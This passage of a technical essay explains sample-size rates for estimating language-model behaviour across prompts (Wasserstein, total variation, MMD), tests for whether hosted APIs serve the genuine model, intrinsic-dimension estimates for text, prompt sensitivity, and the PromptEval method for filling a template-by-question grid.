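where $X$ has distribution $\mu$, $Y$ has distribution $\nu$, and the minimum runs over all ways of pairing them. An equivalent formula, the dual form, uses averages:

$$W(\mu, \nu) = \sup_f \left|\mathbb{E}_\mu f - \mathbb{E}_\nu f\right|,$$

where $f$ runs over all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance.

By the dual form, if the test prompts are within a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 of the prompts in real use, then any behaviour whose rate changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between prompts has an average rate on the test prompts within 0.05 of its average in real use. This bound holds for all such behaviours at once, including those nobody has thought of, whereas Hoeffding's inequality covers only behaviours that the evaluator lists in advance.

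The wider guarantee requires many more samples. In the late 1960s the mathematician Richard Dudley studied the distance between a distribution and a random sample of $n$ points from it. If the distribution has a density on a bounded region of $d$ dimensions, with $d$ above 2, the expected distance shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/d}$. Halving it takes $2^d$ times as many points, which is 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions.

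Weed and Bach (2019), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, extend this result to more general spaces and to other versions of the Wasserstein distance. Their upper bound comes from an explicit plan for moving the mass. Scale the space so that no two points are more than 1 apart. Divide it into cells of diameter at most 1/3, divide those into cells of diameter at most 1/9, and continue for $k^*$ levels. To turn the sample into the true distribution, first correct the imbalances between the largest cells, which moves mass by at most 1. Then correct the imbalances inside each large cell, which moves mass by at most 1/3, and so on. Whatever remains at the end lies within a smallest cell and moves by at most $3^{-k^*}$. Writing $\hat\mu_n$ for the sample and $Q$ for a cell, the total cost is at most

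$$3^{-k^*} + \sum_{k=1}^{k^*} 3^{-(k-1)} \sum_{Q \text{ at level } k} \left|\mu(Q) - \hat\mu_n(Q)\right|.$$

The number of sample points in a cell is binomial, so the cell's imbalance is at most about $\sqrt{\mu(Q)/n}$ on average. Over $K$ cells, the imbalances add up to at most $\sqrt{K/n}$. Level $k$ has about $3^{kd}$ cells, so its share of the cost is of order

$$3^{-k}\sqrt{\frac{3^{kd}}{n}} = \frac{3^{k(d/2-1)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

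If $d$ is above 2, this grows with $k$ and the smallest cells dominate the cost. The best level to stop at, $k^*$, has about as many cells as sample points, $3^{k^*d} \approx n$. Both parts of the cost are then of order $3^{-k^*} = n^{-1/d}$. In one dimension the largest cells dominate, and the cost shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$.

Nearly every sample of a given size is about equally far from the distribution it came from, so the slow rate isn't due to unusually bad samples. Weed and Bach prove that, in any dimension, this distance exceeds its expected value by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$ for a sample of $n$ prompts. With 18,400 prompts, the chance that it exceeds the expected value by 0.01 or more is at most about 2.5%.

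### Choosing the points by hand

Choosing prompts carefully instead of at random cannot improve the exponent, because Weed and Bach's lower bound holds for every distribution concentrated on $n$ points, however one picks or weights them. If balls of diameter $\varepsilon$ around the $n$ points together miss a share $\tau$ of the probability, that share has to move at least $\varepsilon/2$, so the distance is at least $\tau\varepsilon/2$. In $d$ dimensions, $n$ balls will miss a fixed share unless $\varepsilon$ is at least of order $n^{-1/d}$.

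Distances in a cube with sides of length 1 illustrate the problem. Probability is spread evenly over the cube, and the distance between two points is their largest difference in any one coordinate. In 100 dimensions, the average distance from the centre to a random point in the cube is 0.495. With a million points, placed as well as possible, the average distance to the nearest one is still at least 0.43. In ten dimensions, going from one point to a million can reduce the average from 0.45 to 0.11.

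Choosing points carefully can still help when estimating a single average. Weed and Bach note that random sampling is not the best way to estimate the average of one known function. Its error shrinks with the best possible power of the sample size only when the same points must be used for every function that changes gradually.

### Smooth densities

The lower bound applies only to distributions concentrated on $n$ points, so the evaluator can avoid it if the true distribution has a smooth density. The evaluator can then spread the mass of each sample point over its surroundings, so that the estimate also covers the gaps between points. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, showed that the optimal rate for estimating a density is analogous to the rate for estimating a function.

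The cell argument shows how much this helps with the Wasserstein distance. With cells of side $h = n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, the error in the density is of order $h^\beta$. Most of the surpluses and shortages lie in neighbouring places, so the misplaced mass has to move only about $h$. The Wasserstein error is then of order $h^{1+\beta}$, or

$$n^{-(1+\beta)/(2\beta+d)}.$$

In ten dimensions with $\beta = 1$, halving the error takes 64 times as much data, compared with 1,024 times for the raw sample. With $\beta = 2$, it takes about 25 times as much. The improvement depends on the density being smooth, and prompts that thousands of users copy word for word make it spiky. The improvement also applies to a description of the prompt distribution and not to a test set, because an evaluator who runs $n$ prompts is still using a distribution on $n$ points.

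### A finite list of outcomes

Sometimes the outcomes form a list with no useful distance between them, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. The usual measure is then the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu, \nu) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |\mu_k - \nu_k|,$$

which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

The bound on cell imbalances applies here, with outcomes in place of cells. The expected total variation distance between a sample and its source is at most $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{K/n}$, so $K/(4\varepsilon^2)$ samples are enough to bring it down to $\varepsilon$. Up to a constant factor, no method can guarantee this with fewer. Suppose the $K$ outcomes are split into pairs and are all about equally likely, but one outcome in each pair is more likely than the other by a relative amount of order $\varepsilon$. Finding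 out which one takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations of that pair, and there are $K/2$ pairs, so the total is of order $K/\varepsilon^2$.

For a question with ten options and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this bound gives 1,000 samples. For the first token of an answer, with a vocabulary of 100,000, it gives 10 million. For whole answers of 20 tokens, it gives $10^{102}$. Many of those outcomes have almost no probability, which lowers the number of samples needed, but for open text it is still far more than anyone could collect.

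Total variation counts a paraphrase as an entirely different outcome, whereas the Wasserstein distance counts it as a small change. If every possible text is so rare that it never appears twice, a raw sample stays at a total variation distance of nearly 1 from its source, however large the sample is. Using a grader to sort the answers into a few categories makes $K$ small again but loses the differences within each category.

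### Distances that ask for less

Other distances shrink like $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. One family uses a kernel, a function $k(y, y')$ that scores how similar two outputs are. Mathematically, a kernel turns each output into a list of features $\phi(y)$, possibly infinitely long, and multiplies the lists together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the average features of two distributions:

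$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \left\|\mathbb{E}_P\,\phi(Y) - \mathbb{E}_Q\,\phi(Y)\right\|.$$

The squared distance between the average feature vectors of $P$ and $Q$ can be computed from similarity scores $k$ alone. It equals $\mathbb{E}\,k(Y, Y') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Z, Z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(Y, Z)$, where $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $Z$ and $Z'$ are independent draws from $Q$. If every feature vector has length 1, the average over $n$ samples has an expected squared error of at most $1/n$, regardless of the number of features. With 10,000 samples, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.01.

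The sliced Wasserstein distance has a similar advantage. It projects both distributions onto a line, computes the Wasserstein distance there, and averages over many directions. On a line, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative curves. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz bound shows that a sample's whole curve lies within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the true one, so the distance computed from each projection has an error of that order, and so does the average.

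| Distance | Error of a raw sample of size $n$ | Data needed to halve it in 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | $n^{-1/d}$ | 1,024 times |
| Total variation, $K$ outcomes | $\sqrt{K/n}$ | 4 times, from a start that depends on $K$ |
| Total variation, continuous distribution | always 1 | impossible |
| MMD | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Sliced Wasserstein | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |

MMD and projections have faster rates because they compare the distributions in fewer respects, not because they extract more information from the sample. Two very different distributions can therefore be close by these measures.

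The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. Suppose one model answers a request for a reference with "Smith 2019" or "Jones 2021", each half the time, and both papers exist. Another model answers "Smith 2021" or "Jones 2019", each half the time, and neither paper exists. Both models give each name and each year half the time, so the MMD with the Hamming kernel is exactly zero, and no sample size would make it possible to distinguish the two models this way.

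Some kernels, called universal, give an MMD of zero only if the distributions are identical. Even with these kernels, the MMD can be tiny when the distributions differ greatly. The simplest such kernel assigns a pair of texts 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. If two models each choose uniformly from a trillion texts and have no text in common, their total variation distance is 1, but their MMD with this kernel is about 0.0000014. Samples of 1,000 texts from each would almost certainly contain no repeats, so they would give a test using this kernel no evidence that the models differ.

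### Testing whether two models give the same outputs

For some purposes a weaker distance is enough. Many developers use a language model through a company that hosts it and can't see whether the company has altered it. The host might save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, or by substituting a smaller one. To detect such a change, the customer only needs evidence that the output distribution differs from the genuine model's, which doesn't require learning the whole distribution.

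Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test with the Hamming kernel. They had each model continue 25 openings of Wikipedia passages, in five languages, for up to 50 tokens. The test reports a difference if the squared MMD between the two models' outputs is larger than 95% of the values that two samples from the genuine model would produce by chance. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about $10^{255}$ possible 50-token continuations. Yet with an average of only ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations were several kinds of quantization and a watermark.

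The test did much worse when the altered model differed only in storing its weights in 16 bits instead of 32, a change that the kernel is barely sensitive to. It was better at detecting further training. After 42 training steps on computer code, which has little to do with Wikipedia, it still detected the change more than half the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which customers send prompts) for four Llama models. Eleven gave different outputs from the weights Meta had published, and each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

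*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later reported less favourable results. The test's power on smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, its false-alarm rate. The distance between two copies of the same model could also be large when they ran on different software. With enough samples, a test of equal distributions will detect any difference, including harmless ones, so a positive result doesn't show that a host has cheated.

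An auditor can learn more from each query by reducing the output to something simpler. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues for auditors who have their own copy of the model. The test ranks each answer from the host by probability against about 100 answers from the copy. If the models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly, so the auditor only has to check whether a one-dimensional distribution is uniform.

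In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduce the output to a short list of outcomes by using five prompts that ask a model to pick an item from a set, such as a number, a letter or a colour. Models differ in which items they pick most often, even when asked to choose at random. The auditor collects 1,000 answers per prompt from the genuine model once, then 50 per prompt from the suspect service. A chi-squared test compares the frequencies for each prompt, and a combined score gives most weight to the prompts with the clearest differences.

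The experiment covered 16 models and all 240 ways of substituting one for another. For the four models that Miao and colleagues studied in most detail, the test reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time with these 250 requests, for 5 cents or less. But the test was sensitive to settings, and each of the larger changes they tried, such as adding a persona, made GPT-6 Sol fail every time even though it was still the same model. *AgentProv* (2026) proposes comparing which of several equivalent tools a model calls, on the theory that an added instruction changes the wording of an answer more than the choice of tool.

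Miao and colleagues also simulated a service that sends only some requests to a cheaper model, and estimated the share it sends. This share is a single number, so the error falls at the usual rate, roughly halving when the number of answers quadruples. When each model handled half the requests, the typical error was 6.1 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and 3.0 points with 200.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, reduce the output further, to one token with two or three likely values. They look for prompts on which the model's top tokens are almost exactly tied. When one token is clearly the most likely, the model gives that token at temperature zero both before and after a small change to its weights. When two tokens are tied, even a tiny change can break the tie, so that one of them disappears from the answers. To find such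 prompts, they send many short texts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer.

Checking five of these prompts three times each gave an accuracy score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Running this check hourly would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At that cost, a version of the MMD test adapted to temperature zero scored 0.61, and reaching 0.88 would cost $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One host confirmed in its public log that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one.

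Fifteen one-token answers can't show how a model behaves on other prompts. They can reveal that the model has changed because, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out, modifications such as fine-tuning or quantization typically affect all of a model's weights, so their effects show up on almost any prompt. Gao and colleagues' result with training on code supports this. The assumption fails if a service treats the test prompts differently, for example by recognizing them and sending only those to the genuine model. Miao and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

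## Structure that makes high-dimensional estimation feasible

An evaluator can improve on Stone's rate if real prompts fill only a thin part of the space, or if the failure rate $p(x)$ is composed of simpler functions.

### Prompts that vary in few directions

Suppose each prompt has 1,000 coordinates, but all prompts lie on one curve. There are $(1/h)^{1000}$ cells of side $h$, yet the number that the curve passes through is only proportional to $1/h$, and the evaluator can ignore the others. A surface of $d$ dimensions passes through about $(1/h)^d$ cells. The calculation behind Stone's rate then works as before, with the intrinsic dimension $d$ in place of the number of coordinates, and gives a squared error of order

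$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The difficulty of estimation depends on how many balls of radius $\varepsilon$ it takes to cover the set of prompts. If that number grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the set has Minkowski dimension $d$. The set doesn't have to be a smooth surface, since this definition also works for fractals and other irregular sets.

*Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (Havrilla and Liao, 2024) proves a bound of this kind for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The bound assumes a smooth surface and $\beta$ of at most 1. The number of coordinates multiplies the error bound but does not appear in the exponent. The bound holds for a network that fits its training data as well as any network of its type can, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

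Intrinsic dimension also governs how well a sample represents a whole distribution. Weed and Bach prove that the Wasserstein distance between a sample of size $n$ and its distribution shrinks at about $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the distribution's intrinsic dimension. Their definition of $d$ ignores a small share of the probability, so a few stray prompts do not raise it.

But prompts can look low-dimensional just because the sample is small. Suppose they form 100 tight clusters, each with a radius of 0.01 in a space of diameter 1, and inside each cluster they vary in all 1,000 directions. At a coarse scale, this looks like 100 separate points. For $m$ clusters of radius $\Delta$, Weed and Bach show that the Wasserstein error is at most of order $\sqrt{m/n}$ until

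$$n = \frac{m}{(2\Delta)^2},$$

which is 250,000 prompts in this example. Up to that point, quadrupling the sample halves the error bound. By then the bound is comparable to the width of a cluster, and what remains to be learned is the detail inside the clusters, where halving the error takes about $2^{1000}$ times as much data.

The same happens with a distribution that lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a $d$-dimensional surface. The error shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ until $n$ reaches about $(3\varepsilon)^{-d}$, or 1.2 million prompts for $d = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and then shrinks more slowly. An evaluator who needs only an accuracy coarser than $\varepsilon$ never reaches the slow stage. If she needs more, the early rate is a poor guide to how fast the error will shrink later. For almost any sequence of errors whose decline gradually slows, Weed and Bach construct a distribution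 whose error follows that sequence up to a constant factor.

### Functions that depend on few features

Even if prompts vary in every direction, $p$ may depend on only a few of their coordinates. If only three of 1,000 coordinates matter, the exponent is the same as in three dimensions. Finding those three takes comparatively few samples, because the sample size needed to compare candidates grows only with the logarithm of their number. There are about 166 million ways to choose three coordinates from 1,000, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 19.

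An additive model allows every coordinate to matter, but separately:

$$p(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_D(x_D).$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve, and every prompt provides information about all $D$ curves. The squared error therefore shrinks at the one-dimensional rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$, and the number of coordinates affects only the constant factor. The model excludes interactions, so it cannot describe the failure rate exactly if, for example, a request for a recent paper is risky only when the topic is also obscure.

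### Functions built in steps

Composition allows interactions, provided that each step combines only a few quantities. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, studies functions of the form

$$f = g_q \circ g_{q-1} \circ \dots \circ g_0,$$

where the computation starts with $g_0$ and passes its results on to $g_1$, and so on. Each output of step $i$ depends on at most $t_i$ inputs and has smoothness $\beta_i$. Up to logarithmic factors, a suitable deep network achieves a squared error of order

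$$\max_i\; n^{-2\beta_i^*/(2\beta_i^*+t_i)}, \qquad \beta_i^* = \beta_i \prod_{\ell=i+1}^{q} \min(\beta_\ell, 1).$$

The hardest step sets the rate. The product accounts for later steps that magnify earlier errors. For example, the square root has smoothness 1/2 near zero, where it can turn an error of 0.0001 into 0.01. Schmidt-Hieber also proves that no estimator can guarantee a better exponent, as long as no step takes more inputs than any earlier stage has. As with the transformer bound, the network has to come close to the best possible fit. It also has to be sparse, meaning most of its weights are zero.

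One of Schmidt-Hieber's examples is a function of a total. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 features, each scored from 0 to 1, and the failure rate depends only on their sum:

$$p(x) = h(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{1000}),$$

where $h$ changes by at most 1 per unit. The addition step has 1,000 inputs, but it is as smooth as one likes. Taking $\beta = 1{,}000$ for it gives an exponent of $2{,}000/(2{,}000+1{,}000) = 2/3$. The function $h$ has one input and $\beta = 1$, which also gives $2/3$. The squared error is therefore of order $n^{-2/3}$, as if each prompt had a single coordinate.

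An evaluator who knew about the sum could get this rate without a network. She would group prompts with similar totals and take the fraction of failures in each group, even though the prompts in a group may differ in every coordinate. A wavelet series, an older method that adds up localized waves in the original coordinates, cannot pool prompts this way, and Schmidt-Hieber shows that its squared error shrinks no faster than $n^{-2/1002}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the typical error after a million prompts would be 0.01 at the network's rate and 0.99 at the wavelet rate.

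However, the logarithms matter at realistic sample sizes. Schmidt-Hieber's bound contains a factor of $\log^3 n$, which is about 2,600 for a million prompts and makes the guarantee useless, though he suspects that the factor comes from the method of proof. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (Nagler and Langer, 2026) replaces $n$ by $n/\log n$ in the rate and needs no further logarithmic factor. With a million prompts and a one-dimensional hardest step, the logarithm raises the typical error only from 0.01 to 0.024. The result also covers ordinary fully connected networks, which need not be sparse. The rate still omits constants, which typically grow exponentially with dimension and smoothness.

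Nagler and Langer's main addition is to combine composition with low intrinsic dimension at every step. Suppose prompts vary in ten directions, and a model computes 500 features from them before a final step that uses all 500. In Schmidt-Hieber's formula, that step has dimension 500. But if the features change at a bounded rate as the prompt changes, they cannot vary in more directions than the prompts do, so Nagler and Langer use a dimension of at most ten. With $\beta = 1$, the exponent for the final step rises from 2/502 to 2/12. Their result also holds when prompts lie only near a low-dimensional set, as long as the evaluator doesn't need accuracy finer than the prompts' distance from it. Nagler and Langer leave transformers to future work.

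For 1,000 coordinates and $\beta = 2$ throughout, the gains are as follows.

| Structure | Squared error | Data needed to halve the typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | $n^{-4/1004}$ | about $10^{151}$ times |
| Intrinsic dimension of 10 | $n^{-4/14}$ | 128 times |
| Only three coordinates matter | $n^{-4/7}$ | 11 times |
| Composition whose hardest step has two inputs | $n^{-4/6}$ | 8 times |
| Sum of one-input functions | $n^{-4/5}$ | 5.7 times |

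### Estimating dimension from distances

Whether prompts have a low intrinsic dimension is an empirical question. A common estimator, TwoNN, uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each data point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the data are evenly spread nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. A ball with $1/t$ of that radius has $t^{-d}$ of the volume, so

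$$\Pr\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > t\right) = t^{-d}.$$

The logarithm of the ratio then averages $1/d$, which leads to the estimate

$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_i \log(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}.$$

The median ratio is 2 in one dimension, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in 100, so small disturbances affect the estimate more as the dimension rises. The Levina-Bickel estimator uses more neighbours. GRIDE compares the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours, and raising $k$ shows whether the estimate depends on the scale.

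Noise often raises estimates of intrinsic dimension because it spreads points in every direction at short distances. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021) gives an example of noisy two-dimensional data whose estimated dimension is 2.85 at short distances and about 2 at longer ones. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested the TwoNN estimator on 500 noisy points from spheres of known dimension. The estimates were 2 to 18 times too high, and a one-dimensional set was estimated at 18.7. According to *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), noise raises the estimates from all the methods it tested, and a larger sample doesn't necessarily help.

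Estimates can also be too low. In *Local intrinsic dimensionality estimators based on concentration of measure* (2020), TwoNN significantly underestimated the dimension of points spread evenly over a high-dimensional cube. Gupta, Nagarsekar and Shah (2025) report in *eDCF* that TwoNN found the exact dimension in 12.5% of noisy synthetic tests and that their own method did so in at most 25%.

### Measurements on text

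Subject to that caution, studies of language models have consistently found intrinsic dimensions far below the number of coordinates. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues ran five models on 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections (*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, 2024). At each layer they recorded the vector at the last token, the only position with information about the whole sequence. These vectors have 4,096 coordinates, but their intrinsic dimension, estimated with GRIDE, was in the tens at most and peaked in the middle layers. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar peak in six models.

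When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens in the source texts, the dimension in the middle layers fell. Shuffling removes the constraints of grammar and meaning, so it did not make the texts simpler. The low dimension therefore partly reflects which features of a text a model represents, and two texts that differ in ways the model ignores may end up close together.

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) examined 28 open models answering multiple-choice questions. The estimated dimensions of the models' internal representations were mostly between 5 and 37, though the representations had 768 to 4,096 coordinates. All the prompts for a dataset shared a template, which would tend to keep the dimension down.

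*Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) estimated the dimension of the neighbourhood of a single medical text. Language models generated variations of the text (3,000 for GPT-2), and an embedding model gave each variation 768 coordinates. Depending on the temperature, the estimated dimension was 10 to 21 for variations by a Mistral model and 4 to 32 for those by a small Llama model.

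Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, instead measured the dimension of the set of token vectors within one text. It averaged about 8 for scientific writing and 10.5 for fiction and opinion. They had discarded texts with estimates outside the range 2 to 18, so the results had to fall in a fairly narrow band. They also found signs that the set, though locally about ten-dimensional, curves through about 60 dimensions overall. An evaluator who compresses prompts with a linear method may therefore need many more coordinates than the intrinsic dimension.

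None of these studies sampled the prompts that users send to a deployed model, which mix languages, code and long conversations. Even a dimension of ten requires many samples. With $\beta = 1$ and a constant of 1, a million prompts give a typical error of $n^{-1/12}$, or 0.32. With $\beta = 5$ the error would be 0.03, so besides a low dimension, the evaluator needs a smooth failure rate or one of the simpler forms above.

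Havrilla and Liao offer indirect evidence that intrinsic dimension $d$ governs learning from text. With $\beta = 1$, their theory predicts that a model's error falls like $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ as its training data grow. They trained small language models on three datasets, estimated $d$ for each, and found that the predicted exponents were within 0.02 of the observed ones. This tests the estimates of $d$ only loosely. If the true dimension were 15, the exponent would be 0.118, and any dimension from about 13 to 18 would give an exponent within 0.02 of that.

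*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation. It predicts such exponents from two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get farther apart, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues say no earlier theory could quantitatively predict the exponents for modern language models trained on natural text. Their formula matched experiments on two datasets without using an intrinsic dimension.

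### Irregular token embeddings

The first layer of a language model turns each token into a vector, its token embedding. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests whether these vectors lie on a smooth surface, or manifold. On a $d$-dimensional manifold, the number of tokens within a small radius $r$ of a given token grows like $r^d$, so a log-log plot of this number against $r$ is a straight line with slope $d$. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold.

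After correction for the number of tests, the smooth-surface hypothesis was rejected at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and at 33 to 54 tokens in each of three other models. One rejection is enough to rule out a smooth surface for the whole vocabulary, unless the surface bends very sharply at that token. The test cannot confirm the hypothesis at the remaining tokens, because it may have missed irregularities there.

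They also found that the estimated dimension varied widely between tokens, with a median of 389 in GPT-2 at short distances. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, traced the high values to a group of unusually short vectors, which lie near the origin. In a high-dimensional space, two long vectors are typically farther from each other than either is from the origin. The two nearest neighbours of a typical token are therefore both short vectors, at almost the same distance from it. The ratio of those distances is close to 1, which makes the dimension look high.

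Quemy ran the test of Robinson and colleagues on a sample of 4,000 GPT-2 tokens and got a median dimension of 507. Removing the shortest tenth of the vectors lowered the median to 41, so most of the apparent high dimension was an artefact. The test still rejected two tokens, down from three, so the irregularities remain. In Pythia, a family of open models, an apparent rise in dimension from 27 to 122 with model size also disappeared, leaving values between 10 and 17.

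If these irregularities carry over to whole prompts, they violate the assumptions of Havrilla and Liao, who require a manifold. They don't affect the rates of Nagler and Langer, which depend only on how many balls are needed to cover the set. Robinson and colleagues expect prompts that contain irregular tokens to get less stable answers, but leave testing this to future work.

### How steeply behaviour changes

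All of these rates also require the failure rate to change gradually. When $\beta = 1$, $C$ is the most that the failure rate may change per unit of distance, so any pair of prompts gives a lower limit on $C$. Naser's requests for recent references and for seminal ones had fabrication rates 19 percentage points apart. If an embedding places the two wordings 0.05 apart, $C$ is at least 3.8. With $C = 3.8$, the evaluator needs cells 3.8 times narrower than with $C = 1$ to reach the same accuracy, or about 630,000 times as many cells in ten dimensions. A failure rate that changes steeply can therefore increase the number of cells as much as several extra dimensions would.

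Early studies suggested that a prompt's wording and layout can greatly change a model's performance. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites 2024 work in which formatting alone changed performance by up to 76 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They found that much of the sensitivity to template choice came from rigid scoring methods, which mark a correct answer as wrong if it uses a synonym or different phrasing. They conclude that modern models are more robust to template choice than researchers had believed.

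*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports 140,000 answers from four models on seven tasks with five output formats. Sensitivity to format differed sharply between models, and accuracy differences were closely tied to whether the grading program could read the answer. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested five chat models on 120 tasks and found potential gains from changing a prompt's vocabulary, syntax or word forms.

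Since $p(x)$ is the probability that the grader marks an output, its smoothness depends on the grader as well as the model. A grader that recognizes paraphrases can make $p$ smoother without any change to the model. But steadier benchmark scores are limited evidence of smoothness, because a model can score 80% with each of two templates and fail on different questions. Testing smoothness requires comparing failure rates on the same question under both wordings, with enough repeated answers to separate a real difference from chance.

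Large differences between paraphrases can come from a steep but continuous change, which has the same practical effect as a jump if it is steep enough. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats a language model as a function and analyses it with a Taylor expansion, which approximates the change in output by the slope times the distance moved. If an embedding gives the same coordinates to two prompts with different failure rates, $p$ is not a function of those coordinates, and smoothness cannot help.

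### Checking a structural assumption

It is hard to tell from a sample alone whether the structure exists. Any finite set of prompts lies on some curve, so the sample is always consistent with a low dimension unless we limit how sharply the curve can bend. If the prompts form tight clusters, a high dimension may not be apparent until the sample is very large. Composition is no easier to confirm, because the same function can have many decompositions and, as Schmidt-Hieber notes, data cannot identify the individual steps.

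The evaluator can still check how well an assumption works on average. Suppose she uses it to predict a failure rate $\hat p(x)$ for every prompt, then draws fresh prompts and runs each one twice, getting labels $B_1$ and $B_2$. Because the two answers are independent given the prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(B_1 - \hat p(x))(B_2 - \hat p(x)) \mid x\right] = (p(x) - \hat p(x))^2.$$

The mean of these products estimates her average squared error and, like any average, requires no assumption about dimension or smoothness. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 29,000 fresh prompts are enough to bring the estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence. But if one prompt in a thousand always fails and she predicts a 0% failure rate for those prompts, they add only 0.001 to her average squared error, which is too little for this check to detect.

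## Models that predict behaviour on untested prompts

An evaluator who has tested some prompts can fit a model to the results and use it to predict results on the rest. The simplest models use only the pattern of successes and failures. Others add features of the prompt, scores from an inexpensive grader, or earlier results from other AI systems.

### Filling in a grid

In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced PromptEval, a method for measuring how a model's accuracy varies with the prompt template, the fixed wording and layout that surround each question. They tested it on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using 100 templates. Testing every question with every template requires about 1.4 million answers per model.

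One subject can be represented as a grid with 100 rows for templates and 250 columns for questions. The cell $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if the model answers question $j$ correctly in template $i$, and 0 otherwise. A template's accuracy $S_i$ is the average of its row, and the goal is to estimate the distribution of the 100 row averages. The 5th percentile of this distribution, for example, measures how well the model does for a user who words prompts badly.

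Two ordinary runs, each with a single template, would fill 500 of the 25,000 cells. PromptEval spreads the same number of evaluations randomly but evenly over the grid, so that each template gets five questions and each question appears in two templates. An average of five answers has a standard error of about 20 percentage points when accuracy is 70%. For most models, the best and worst templates in a subject differ by only about 10 points on average, so the raw template averages would be mostly noise.

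PromptEval therefore fits a model with one term for each template and one for each question:

$$\Pr(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is how much template $i$ helps and $\beta_j$ is how hard question $j$ is. Psychologists call this the Rasch model and use it to score exams. Raising $\theta_i$ by 1 lifts a question from 50% to 73%, and one from 90% to 96%. Fitting the terms to the observed cells is an ordinary logistic regression, which takes seconds on a laptop. The fitted model then fills in the empty cells, and each row average combines real and predicted results:

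$$\hat S_i = \frac{1}{J}\left(\sum_{j\ \text{observed}} Y_{ij} + \sum_{j\ \text{unobserved}} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat\theta_i - \hat\beta_j)}}\right),$$

where $J$ is the number of questions. Sorting the 100 estimates gives the quantiles.

Five answers are still very little evidence about a template's own term, $\theta_i$. More elaborate versions of PromptEval compute $\theta_i$ from features of the template, such as 25 numbers condensed from its text embedding. The regression then learns 25 weights instead of 100 separate terms, and answers to one template also inform the estimates for similarly worded ones.

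Maia Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the quantiles across all 100 templates using only as many evaluations as two ordinary runs. The median often needed only 200 cells per subject, less than 1% of the grid, but extreme quantiles needed more. Their proof that the estimates converge assumes that the statistical model is correct. A template that helps with algebra and hurts with geometry would violate it, because $\theta_i$ shifts every question in the same direction. The quantiles also describe only these 100 templates, not every wording users might choose.

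### Fitting the distribution directly

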